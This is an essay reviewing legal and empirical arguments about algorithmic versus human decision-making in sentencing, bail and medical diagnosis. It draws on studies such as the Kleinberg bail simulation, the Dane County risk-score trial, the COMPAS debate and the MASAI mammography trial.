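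Algorithms have no noise, according to Next Big Idea Club's summary of *Noise*, because the same inputs should produce the same outputs. Those outputs can still be wrong, since a program that sentenced every burglar to ten years would also be free of noise. *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, a critical notice in the Michigan Law Review, criticizes the book for glossing over how AI works. This gap matters for language models, which can give different answers to the same question, or to the same facts in different words, so a court that bought one for its consistency would have to test how consistent it is.

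Removing noise also leaves bias in place. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, thinks algorithms can counteract cognitive biases because they don't take mental shortcuts, but he accepts that they can perpetuate discrimination that has affected their inputs or the outcome they predict. An arrest record, for instance, reflects where the police looked for crime as well as what people did.

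Consistency can be a fault. Just Security's *Process Rights and the Automation of Public Services through AI* distinguishes noise, where similar cases are treated differently, from rigidity, where different cases are treated the same. If one man steals £500 to gamble and another steals the same amount to buy medicine for his child, a program with no input for motive will give them the same sentence. Many people would prefer a judge who is somewhat inconsistent but asks about motive.

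### Four grounds for a right to a human decision

Huq examines four grounds for a right to a human decision and finds that none supports a general right. He first argues that no decision is purely the machine's, because people choose the goal, the data and the design of every program. The right must therefore mean that a human considers the case *after* the program has classified the person, and its defenders must explain why that timing matters.

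One explanation is that humans make the decisions more accurate. Huq replies that for tasks both can do, machines often make fewer errors overall. He adds that American courts recognise no personal right to a correct decision, only to a process that keeps errors acceptably rare. He is more concerned about errors that fall mainly on one race or sex. But the common measures of equal error rates generally conflict with one another, and returning to human judges may produce the same unequal pattern with more errors in total. All this depends on the task, and where humans are more accurate, the same focus on outcomes is a reason to use them.

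Another reason to involve a human is that people may want to take part in a decision about them even if it makes no difference to the result. Huq points out that defendants mostly speak through lawyers, and that a courtroom may baffle them as much as a program would. The state also doesn't always give reasons for its decisions. Police usually give none for a stop, and the Supreme Court usually gives none when it refuses to hear a case. A hearing can also be humiliating, because a powerful stranger discusses your failings in public, perhaps in a hurry, and may dislike you. Huq's points are stronger for welfare claims than for sentencing, because a claimant may well prefer a form to an interview, while a man facing prison usually has more to explain.

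Participation can also change the result, because people know things about themselves that aren't in the file. Huq cites an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, in which an automated background check wrongly flagged an Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, who was then refused federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

Huq answers that a right of review would also go to people whom the program had classified correctly, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors. They would appeal too, and the reviewer couldn't easily tell who was honest. Who appealed would probably depend more on money and education than on merit. Every undeserved success would hurt someone else, such as a needy family that doesn't get the housing, or the victim of a violent crime by a man who should have stayed in jail. Where the law lists the facts that count,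 a new fact outside the list wouldn't change the decision. Huq would prefer to spend the money on better data, which would help everyone in Taylor's position.

Huq also has evidence that adding human discretion can do harm. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal sentencing guidelines, which he regards as a very simple algorithm, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges then increased sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities also grew. Still, Taylor needed someone to correct a record, and an agency could offer that without reopening every decision. Huq's argument is also weaker where the law leaves the list of relevant facts open, as sentencing law often does.

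The third ground is that a program fails to treat people as individuals, because it judges them by what similar people have done. Huq replies that human judgment relies on generalisations too, while a program can take account of many facts about one person. He takes a narrower version more seriously, which he illustrates with an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can guess that the screen is blue, but a friend who walks past can see that it is. If the screen weren't blue, the friend would notice, but the owner would still believe it was.

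A court that punished people on statistical evidence would give them less reason to obey the law, since their chance of punishment would not depend on what they did. Statistics may therefore be good enough to predict whether a defendant will return to court, but not to convict him of burglary. A man convicted because most people like him are guilty also seems to have a serious complaint of his own, although Huq says the individual has no grounds to object because deterrence is the state's interest. But his complaint is about the evidence, and it would be just as strong if a human jury had relied on the same statistics.

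Huq's last ground is harm to society. Machines make decisions cheaper, so governments may use their coercive powers more often. Machines may also give more power to the organisations that hold the data, and slow the development of the law, because a program needs a fully specified goal, while human judges can adapt a vague one as values change. Huq sympathises with these worries but doubts that scattered, vulnerable individuals could use a personal right to restrain a government or a large company. Winter, who thinks AI could make courts fairer, sees the threat to judicial independence as a far greater long-term danger than bias or secrecy and has no clear solution to it.

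These harms are outcomes, so they count under the outcome view. They might justify a law that keeps human judges even if no defendant has a right to one. Huq's position allows this, since he accepts that human decisions can be a useful part of institutional design.

### A right to a better decision

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision in place of a right to a human decision. A well-calibrated program, in Huq's sense, must not rely on flawed training data, must meet common industry standards, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. This is broader than the statistical sense, in which a risk score is calibrated if, among the people it gives a 20% chance of reoffending, about 20% do reoffend. The right concerns the quality of the whole system, so a person who received a wrong decision from a well-built program would not necessarily have been wronged.

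Huq would limit machine decisions to high-volume work with plenty of past data and a definite outcome to predict. He includes the predictive parts of bail and sentencing but excludes decisions with an ethical component, which rules out much of what courts do. His proposal depends heavily on the standards set for the machines. An industry can set itself low standards, and Huq himself says many of the programs governments now use are highly flawed.

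In *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review, Cary Coglianese takes Huq's argument to support a right to the better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it. He suggests that people may eventually call for a right to a *machine* decision where machines do better. A defendant could then object to being sentenced by a human. Coglianese thinks many people would already prefer an automated system to officials who treat them perfunctorily or keep them waiting for years. In their joint article, he and Alicia Lai advise governments to ask case by case whether a program would demonstrably improve on what they do now.

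### What a human hearing would have to be worth

Sunstein recommends cost-benefit tests for government algorithms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Using Algorithms in Governance* (2023). Such a test can include process value if someone is willing to put a figure on it. Suppose a court system hears 10,000 cases a year. If human judges get 12% of them wrong and a program would get 9% wrong, the program would make 900 errors instead of 1,200, or 300 fewer.

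Let C be the average harm of one error and V the process value of one human hearing, in the same unit. Keeping the judges means accepting 300 extra errors, at a cost of 300 × C, in return for 10,000 human hearings, worth 10,000 × V. The judges are worth keeping if

10,000 × V > 300 × C, which means V > 0.03 × C.

So a human hearing is worthwhile only if its process value, V, is more than 3% of the harm of an error. If a typical error is a needless year in prison, 3% of that is about 11 days. A defendant who doesn't know whether the court will get his case wrong can ask whether he would serve 11 extra days to have a human judge. If the judges also cost more to employ than the program costs to run, V has to make up for that difference too.

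The higher the stakes, the more a hearing must be worth to justify the extra errors. If the typical error is ten needless years in prison, the hearing must be worth almost 110 days. Extra errors do the most harm in the most serious decisions, which are also the ones people often say most need a human. That claim can still be right if process value grows at least as fast as the harm of a mistake. This is possible, since the condemnation in a murder sentence matters far more than that in a fine.

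The 300 is a net figure. Perhaps the judges and the program are both wrong in 700 cases, the judges alone in 500, and the program alone in 200. Switching to the program would then correct 500 decisions but get 200 wrong that the judges would have got right.

The formula also treats all errors alike. If the judges wrongly jail 600 people and wrongly release 600, while the program wrongly jails 700 and wrongly releases 200, the program makes 300 fewer errors. But it does more harm if jailing a harmless person is more than four times as bad as releasing a dangerous one. To judge which of them decides better, we must first decide how bad each kind of error is.

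### Sentences without a right answer

The calculation also assumes that someone can count the errors. A hospital often can, because a biopsy provides ground truth, an independent check on whether the decision was correct. But nothing that happens later can show a court that a burglar should have got two years instead of three. If he reoffends, the court learns that he was dangerous, but his sentence also depended on what he deserved. An error rate of 12% may therefore have no meaning in sentencing.

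The outcome theorist can reply that if nobody can measure a program's errors, nobody can show that human judges are accurate either. Hasday (2025), in *Accuracy and the Robot Judge*, looks for other ways to compare the two. Sometimes everyone agrees that the machine is more accurate. Minor-league baseball has used a radar system to call balls and strikes, and even its critics concede that it is more accurate than human umpires, who get about 8% of these calls wrong. There is no such agreement about any program used in court.

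Hasday also suggests testing whether a program or a lower-court judge better matches the decisions that judges reach on appeal. This could work for disputes about what the law means, but it would work less well for sentencing, because appeal courts tend to leave a sentence alone unless it is far outside the usual range. A program could match their decisions nearly every time just by avoiding extreme sentences.

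He also suggests a program that replicates the decision of the majority of qualified judges. He bases this on Condorcet's jury theorem. If each judge is more likely to be right than wrong, and they err independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. With three judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648). But judges with similar backgrounds may share a prejudice, and then their mistakes are not independent. The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer.

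Others use a different measure. In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Jack Kieffaber (2026) imagines a new democracy in which human legislators write the laws and a state language model called Judge.AI applies them and can give people advisory opinions before they act. He argues that textualists, who think judges should follow the words of a statute, have to welcome such a system. Hasday describes Kieffaber's measure as predictability. Someone who thinks a judge should sometimes soften a harsh law will reject that measure, so people who disagree about what judges are for will also disagree about how to score them.

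The argument from noise requires less agreement about the right answer. If 100 judges read the same file and 60 choose prison while 40 choose probation, at least 40 of them are wrong, whichever answer is right. Disagreement therefore sets a minimum error rate even when nobody knows the answer. But this argument also assumes that only one answer is right. Huq himself notes, citing Kevin Cole, that we need an idea of why we punish before we can tell which differences between sentences are unwarranted. If the aim is consistency, a printed scale of penalties would achieve it without AI.

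### Values with no common scale

For some offenders there may be no single best sentence. A judge might have to choose between prison and a community sentence for a mother who has committed fraud. Prison would reflect how serious the fraud was, while a community sentence would spare her two small children. The judge may think neither option is better, yet the two don't seem exactly equal. If they were, taking a week off the prison term would make prison the better choice, and it doesn't seem to. Philosophers call values incommensurable when no common scale measures them both.

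A program would have to give the children's interests a fixed weight against deterrence and desert, and no fact makes any one weight correct. Huq considers Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett's case for automated adjudication the most sophisticated one, but he objects that they assume the law has only one aim, such as efficiency, when few questions in public law involve a single aim.

The outcome theorist replies that judges also give these interests some weight, but don't say how much. Winter argues that AI can show policymakers their options. In a simulation of bail decisions in New York City, they could choose between releasing thousands more people without increasing crime and preventing thousands of crimes without jailing more people. A legislature can debate that choice in public. The Just Security article likewise expects people to keep setting the principles for distributing public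 resources, with machines applying them.

This is a good reply when people can strike the balance before they know the details of the case. They can probably do that for bail, but it is harder in the mother's case because no legislature can foresee every family. If prison and the community sentence are both defensible, a program can't be more accurate than a judge who chooses either of them. The difference in errors and the break-even point are then both zero, so any process value beyond the cost of the hearing is enough to justify a human judge. The outcome theorist can still object that a similar mother may get the opposite sentence from a different judge.

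Courts have to choose between process value and accuracy even if, as one could object, the two are incommensurable and the formula can't compare them. When human judges err, people are wrongly jailed. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) reports an estimate that the strictest bail judges could jail only 48.2% as many people without losing any of the current reduction in crime. If that is right, the objection is hard to defend to the people jailed unnecessarily. But the estimate concerns bail, which has a measurable outcome, so it doesn't show that a program would spare anyone a wrongful *sentence*.

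### The same mistake in every court

A program that every court uses makes the same mistakes in all of them. It might, for example, count a missed court date against a defendant who was in hospital at the time. Some judges would do that and others wouldn't, but the program would do it to every defendant with that record, each time he came to court, and his lawyer would have no conflicting decisions to cite on appeal.

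Replacing many judges with a single program changes the risk even if it doesn't change the average error rate. If each of 100 judges independently has a 10% chance of holding a serious prejudice, about ten of them will hold one, and roughly a tenth of defendants will be exposed to it. If a single program has a 10% chance of an equally serious fault, there is a 90% chance that no defendant is exposed and a 10% chance that all of them are. A country could reasonably accept a slightly higher error rate to avoid that risk. Volokh's main practical worries about AI judges are hacking and the exploitation of glitches. Both are worse with a single system, because a trick that worked in one case could work in thousands.

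Huq replies that reformers can correct a machine's bias centrally. Once engineers fix the mistake about hospital stays, every court has the correction, but changing the habits of thousands of judges takes years and may not work. Auditors can also give a program two files that are identical except for the defendant's address and see whether the result changes. They can't easily run that test on a judge, because she would notice that she had read the same file twice.

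But somebody has to find the fault and want to fix it. Huq concedes that agencies may have financial reasons not to correct bad records. Wrongful detentions before trial stay hidden, so a bail program that was too harsh on one group could look successful for years. A court system could guard against this by letting judges decide a random sample of cases without seeing the program's recommendation. They would release some of the people the program would have jailed, and the court could see how those people behaved. The outcome view can support keeping judges as a check on the program, but this wouldn't give defendants a right to a human judge.

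## Who decides better: the human, the machine or the two together?

Under the outcome view, each decision should go to whoever makes it better, so applying the view requires evidence about who that is. The evidence differs between medicine and law. In a trial of more than 100,000 Swedish women, radiologists working with AI caught a larger share of breast cancers than those working without it. In a Wisconsin county, a judge made no better bail decisions with a risk score than without one.

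In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on risk assessment tools and separate three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a person, and whether a person decides better with its help. A tool that does well on one may not do well on the next. For example, a tool could predict more accurately than every judge and still have no effect on their decisions because they ignore it.

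### Breast screening with one radiologist fewer

Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether a program could take over part of that work. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI support and 52,872 to the usual double reading, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the AI group, the program decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and helped them detect tumours.

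Cancers that everyone missed are the hardest screening mistakes to count, because nobody does a biopsy on a woman with a clear scan. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last scheduled one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). That is about 82 women with AI and 93 without.

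The researchers designed the trial to show that AI support was not worse by more than a set margin, and it did. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the result as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses, but a difference of eleven women in groups of this size could easily be due to chance.

The evidence that AI support finds more cancers at screening is stronger. epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening* gives a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists using AI therefore caught about seven more of every 100 cancers without raising more false alarms. In earlier analyses of the same trial, they also had 44% less reading to do and detected 29% more cancers, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to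 fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

Finding more cancers doesn't necessarily prevent more harm, because some small tumours would never have caused any. If the extra cancers found are dangerous, fewer dangerous cancers should surface later. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers in the AI group. This result is encouraging, but it is also based on small numbers.

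At least one radiologist read every scan in both groups. The trial is therefore good evidence for replacing the second reader, but it didn't test whether a hospital could clear low-scoring scans without a radiologist.

### Doctors and language models

Doctors have had more trouble benefiting from AI when working out a diagnosis from a patient's history, which is a broader task than reading a scan. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference works, and half had only the reference works. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

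So doctors with access to the model did hardly any better than doctors without it, even though the model was better at diagnosis than they were. Perhaps the doctors trusted their own first ideas too much. They may also have asked the model poor questions, since they had to write their own prompts, while the researchers wrote a careful one for testing the model alone.

Pairing doctors with a model worked better for decisions about what to do next. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh and colleagues tested 92 doctors on choices such as how to treat a patient and what to tell them. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 points higher than doctors without it, and roughly the same as the model alone. But the marking scheme for such a test records what a group of experts thinks best, which is a weaker check than a laboratory result.

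In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step exercise. The doctor or program starts with a short description, asks questions, orders tests and then gives a diagnosis. The best version of their system, working alone, was right in 85.5% of cases, while 21 experienced doctors averaged 20%.

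That gap would be smaller in a real clinic. The researchers didn't let the doctors search the internet or consult colleagues, as they would with a baffling patient. Every patient in the test also had a real disease, usually a rare one. A program that suspected rare diseases in everyone would do well on such a test, but in practice it would send thousands of healthy people for unnecessary scans. Newer models may well score higher on the same cases, but that wouldn't show that they avoid this problem.

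### A judge with and without a risk score

Researchers have also run a randomised trial in court, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as the first of its kind in the field. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses 1,891 bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin. At each hearing, the judge could either release the person on a promise to return or demand cash bail. In a randomly chosen half of cases, the judge also saw the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses age and criminal history to score three risks: missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turned the scores into a recommendation for or against cash bail.

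A court can't learn how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision under study selects which outcomes they can observe.

Randomisation partly solves this problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 hearings are randomly assigned to each of two groups, and the judge sees the score in only one. Without the score, the judge releases 750 people on a promise to return, and 150 of them miss court. With the score, the judge also releases 750, but only 130 miss court. We can't see how many of the 250 people on cash bail in each group would have missed court if released. But because the groups were formed by chance, both should contain about the same number of people who would miss court if released. If the judge releases 20 fewer of them with the score, about 20 more must be among those on bail. Since the number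 on bail is still 250, the judge has also demanded bail from about 20 fewer people who would have returned anyway. The score has therefore prevented about 40 errors, although we can't tell how many errors there were in total.

In the actual trial, the score had some influence on the judge, whose decisions differed from the recommendation in about 30% of cases without it and about 25% with it. But the share of wrong decisions did not change by more than chance would explain for any of the three risks. The result was the same for men and women, and for white and non-white defendants.

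Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the recommendation had taken effect automatically. They could calculate only a range for the difference, but using the tool alone would clearly have meant requiring bail from more people who didn't need it. When they gave the same information to Llama 3, a language model, its decisions were also harsher than the judge's and included more mistakes overall.

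Whether the judge is better than the tool still depends on how we weigh the errors. For new violent crime, the data favour the judge if releasing someone who then commits such a crime is at most about 2.9 times as bad as demanding bail unnecessarily. Many people would consider the mistaken release far worse than that, and for them the trial does not settle whether the judge or the tool is better. The data did not favour the tool at any of the weights the researchers tried.

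The analysis also covers only about 40% of the cases in the trial, all from one county. It is good evidence about this tool in this court but much weaker evidence about risk scores in general.

### The New York bail simulation

The best-known evidence in favour of machines in court comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), which used records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers trained a program on some of the cases to predict who would miss court, then tested it on others. New York suited the study because state law required judges to consider only that risk, so they could not justify releasing a defendant who was likely to miss court on other grounds, such as public safety.

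The program predicted a 62.6% chance of missing court for the 1% of defendants it rated riskiest. Judges released almost half of them, and 56.3% of those released did miss court. The judges might have known the risk and accepted it. To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues compared lenient judges with strict ones. Cases go to whichever judge is working that day, so both kinds of judge see similar defendants. If strict judges simply tolerate less risk, the extra people they jail should be the riskiest of those a lenient judge would release.

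Most of the extra people whom stricter judges jailed were not the riskiest defendants. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have filled all their extra jail places from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third of the extra people they jailed came from that group. Across all the stricter judges, the jailing rate was 13 percentage points higher than among the most lenient fifth, and the rate of missed court appearances was 18.7% lower. Jailing people in order of predicted risk would have achieved the same reduction with an increase of only 6.3 points. The estimate quoted earlier, that the strictest judges could jail 48.2% as many people, comes from this comparison. It applies to the extra people whom stricter judges jail, and "crime" in it means failing to appear in court.

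This comparison is fairly secure because it relies only on the behaviour of people whom some judge released. The more famous figures are Kleinberg and colleagues' estimates that a program could cut missed appearances by about 25% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by about 42% with no more missed appearances. But such a program would release some people whom the judges had jailed, which brings back the selective labels problem. To get these figures, the researchers assumed that those people would behave like released defendants with similar records.

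That assumption fails if judges see something that the records leave out. Two men may have the same age, charge and history, but one tells the judge that he doesn't intend to come back. The judge jails him and releases the other, who returns. Because their files are identical, the program treats both men as safe. Kleinberg and colleagues repeated the calculation with much more pessimistic assumptions about such cases. According to Winter, the gains then shrink to 14.4% fewer missed appearances or 18.5% fewer people in jail. These are still large improvements in a system that jails people who haven't been convicted.

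On the whole, what judges saw in the courtroom seems to have misled them. The researchers trained a second program to predict the judges' decisions from the records. Releasing defendants in the order it suggested gave better results than the judges' actual decisions. The program had less information than the judges, but it applied their usual standards to every case, without whatever had swayed them on the day. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they were lenient with high-risk people arrested for something minor and strict with low-risk people arrested for something serious.

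Later work with the same data supports a more limited conclusion. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the economist Ashesh Rambachan found in 2024 that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes about risk. Replacing judges with a program only in the cases where they made such mistakes gave better results, but replacing them in every case did so only for some ways of weighing jail against missed appearances.

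The findings from New York and Wisconsin are compatible because they concern different programs. Kleinberg and colleagues built the New York program with machine learning from hundreds of thousands of local cases. The Wisconsin tool adds up points for a few facts about a person's age and record. Most tools that courts use are of this older type, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine learning system in use, at the Pennsylvania parole board. The strongest evidence that machines outperform judges therefore concerns a type of program that courts rarely use.

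American pretrial tools are mediocre at predicting who will offend or miss court. A common measure is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a random person who goes on to do either than to a random person who doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. In a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six of these tools scored between 0.64 and 0.73. At 0.7, a tool ranks roughly three in every ten pairs in the wrong order.

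### Unequal errors in the COMPAS score

A program can be accurate on average and still make its mistakes mainly about one group. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and fellow journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, using the records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They reported that COMPAS had rated 44.9% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher risk, but only 23.5% of the white ones. The opposite error was more common for white defendants. Among people who reoffended, the tool had rated 47.7% of white defendants and 28.0% of Black defendants as lower risk.

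The company that sold COMPAS, then called Northpointe, replied that the score was fair because Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both sides' figures were broadly right, and an example with invented numbers shows how that is possible.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high risk | 600, of whom 420 reoffend (70%) | 200, of whom 140 reoffend (70%) |
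| Rated low risk | 400, of whom 80 reoffend (20%) | 800, of whom 160 reoffend (20%) |
| Non-reoffenders rated high risk | 180 of 500 (36%) | 60 of 700 (9%) |
| Reoffenders rated low risk | 80 of 500 (16%) | 160 of 300 (53%) |

A "high risk" rating means a 70% chance of reoffending in both groups, which meets Northpointe's standard. But among people who will never offend again, those in group A are four times as likely to get that rating as those in group B, because the reoffending rate is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. Unless the groups reoffend at the same rate, no imperfect tool can satisfy both standards.

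Choosing between the standards is a moral question. A judge reading the score needs it to mean the same thing for every defendant. A defendant who will stay out of trouble has more reason to care how often the tool labels people like him dangerous. A human judge who estimated everyone's risk as well as the evidence allowed would face the same mathematical conflict.

The difference between groups may also partly reflect policing, since a tool's designers usually count a rearrest or a new conviction as reoffending. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020) point out in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* that the selective labels problem further complicates the comparison. Researchers can compare error rates among Black and white defendants awaiting trial only for those whom judges released, and judges may have used different standards for each group.

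The evidence on COMPAS doesn't settle whether machines discriminate more than judges do. In the New York simulation, a program could reduce both missed appearances and the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. In a well-known 2018 experiment, untrained volunteers recruited online predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the design helped the volunteers, who learned after each case whether they had been right. In later experiments without that feedback, which judges rarely get, people did considerably worse.

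### Measuring judgment without an answer key

No test or court record can confirm that a sentence was right, so researchers who study sentencing and legal reasoning measure something else, and the value of each result depends on the measure they chose.

One possible measure of who decides better is reoffending. In 2003 Virginia introduced a tool to identify low-risk offenders who could avoid prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the economists Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed it. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison, but slightly more would have reoffended. A legislature can learn from this what it would gain and lose by relying on the tool, but not whether the sentences would have been more just.

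*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated, with the language model GPT-4o, an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 American federal judges. Each judge had decided an imaginary appeal in a war crimes case. The experimenters varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent. The judges responded to how sympathetic the defendant seemed, but GPT-4o ignored this and responded to precedent, as law students had done. The researchers could not get it to behave like the judges by changing its instructions.

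Someone who thinks that judges should apply the law without regard to who is in front of them will prefer GPT-4o's decisions. Posner is less sure. In an April 2026 lecture, reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges. He worries that the model learned law from published opinions, which give the official reasons for decisions and leave out much of what moves experienced judges. But the experiment can't show that the judges' sympathy improved their rulings. Their sympathy could equally be the kind of irrelevant influence that made New York's judges worse at bail decisions.

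Posner also described an experiment in which the question came closer to having a right answer. Participants had to decide which state's law applied to a dispute, under rules that settled the matter. Human judges were inconsistent and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models applied the rules correctly every time.

A language model's answer to a legal question may change with the wording. In *Not ready for the bench* (2025), researchers asked models whether legal texts, as an ordinary speaker would understand them, covered particular facts. Changing a question's format could completely change a model's conclusion, and the models' answers matched people's judgments only weakly to moderately. The experiments tested particular models, and developers have since released better ones.

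The largest experiment with real judges measured how much work they did. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly divided 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan into three groups. The first group got JudgeGPT, an assistant built on Pakistani statutes and rulings, and training in how to use it. The second got JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law. The third got only the general course. The judges trained to use JudgeGPT used it about four times as much as the second group, mainly to clarify legal concepts and help with drafting.

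Districts where more judges had both the assistant and the specific training finished more cases, according to court records. In a typical district, the effect was 6.3% more cases a year. Faster courts are a benefit in a country with over two million pending cases and fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. The researchers found no sign that decisions got worse. Appeals fell slightly, and the quality of written judgments rose slightly, as scored by a language model whose ratings experts had checked.

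Appeals are only a rough guide to correctness, though. A losing party may accept a ruling because it is right, because an appeal costs too much, or because a well-written judgment makes a wrong ruling look sound. The last possibility matters most here, since an AI assistant is good at producing well-written text. A better test would be to have experienced judges decide the same cases without seeing the original rulings.

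Researchers can measure reoffending, consistency, speed and agreement with other judges, but someone still has to argue that these are what make a criminal sentence good. A program that diagnosed patients more accurately than doctors would have passed a harder test than one that agreed with most judges on sentences for burglary.

### Why a pair can do worse than its better half

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pools the results of 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, while the results were more promising for creating things such as text. These findings challenge the assumption, made in many proposals for AI in courts and hospitals, that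 a human and a machine together will outperform either one alone.

Working together tended to help when people alone were more accurate than the AI, and to hurt when the AI alone was more accurate. In one example, people spotted 55% of fake hotel reviews correctly, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%.

Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose a program gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a person overrides it 20 times. Each override either corrects a mistake or creates one. If the person chooses at random, about 2 of the 20 overrides will correct a mistake and 18 will create one, so the pair makes 26 errors where the program alone made 10. To reduce errors, the person has to be right in more than half of the overrides, which is hard when only a tenth of the program's decisions are wrong and gets harder as the program improves.

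Experiments on predicting reoffending fit this pattern. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe one in which participants with algorithmic advice predicted better than participants without it, but still much worse than the algorithm. In another, people who saw the advice changed their prediction in only 7% of cases.

Some judges know when to override a program's bail recommendation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied whether judges who do so make better or worse decisions than the program. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a minority of the 62 judges in the study did better. These judges were much less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. Those who did worse tended to jail people with an address in another state, which is a poor predictor of misconduct. Both groups had facts that the program lacked,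 but only some judges could tell which facts mattered. A court that could identify the good judges might reasonably let them override the program more freely than their colleagues.

People can also fail by overriding machines too rarely. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or rely on its lack of a warning, even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 45%.

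Judges show less sign of automation bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no evidence that judges treat risk scores as a shortcut, and in Virginia the tool's influence faded over time. These findings conflict with Green's (2022) more general conclusion, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. The conflict is partly about what counts as failure. A judge who rejects sound advice isn't showing automation bias, but she isn't correcting the program's mistakes either.

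Judges may also follow a program for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail hearings in which only some cases came with an explicit recommendation. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 50% more common in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame, because if a released defendant committed a violent crime, they could point out that the program had recommended release. This protection could improve decisions where fear of bad publicity had made judges too harsh, but a wrong recommendation would protect them just as well.

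The timing of an AI assessment may also matter. In two experiments reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, participants judged a legal case from witness testimony and received an AI assessment either before or after giving their own verdict. When the assessment was wrong, people who had already given a verdict were more accurate than people who had seen the assessment first. When it was right, seeing it first seemed to help in the smaller experiment, but the larger one found no significant benefit. The participants weren't sitting judges, so the result may not carry over to them, but a court could easily test this by having judges write down a provisional decision before they see the assessment.

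## Which medical decisions need a human?

The argument that criminal sentencing needs a human judge but diagnosis doesn't need a human doctor compares sentencing with the medical decision that best suits a machine. Doctors, hospitals and insurers also choose treatments, ask for consent, decide which patient gets the last intensive care bed, refuse to pay for operations, and end life support for people who can no longer speak. Accuracy matters in all of these decisions but isn't enough for most of them.

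### Diagnosis without an explanation

In a 2019 essay, the philosopher Alex John London argues that much of medicine has never met the standard critics often apply to opaque diagnostic programs, that an expert should be able to explain a conclusion. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise moods for half a century and still aren't sure why it does. In both cases they relied on evidence that the drug helped. A doctor's judgment about an unusual patient can be just as opaque, because it may depend on patterns she has learned from experience and can't put into words.

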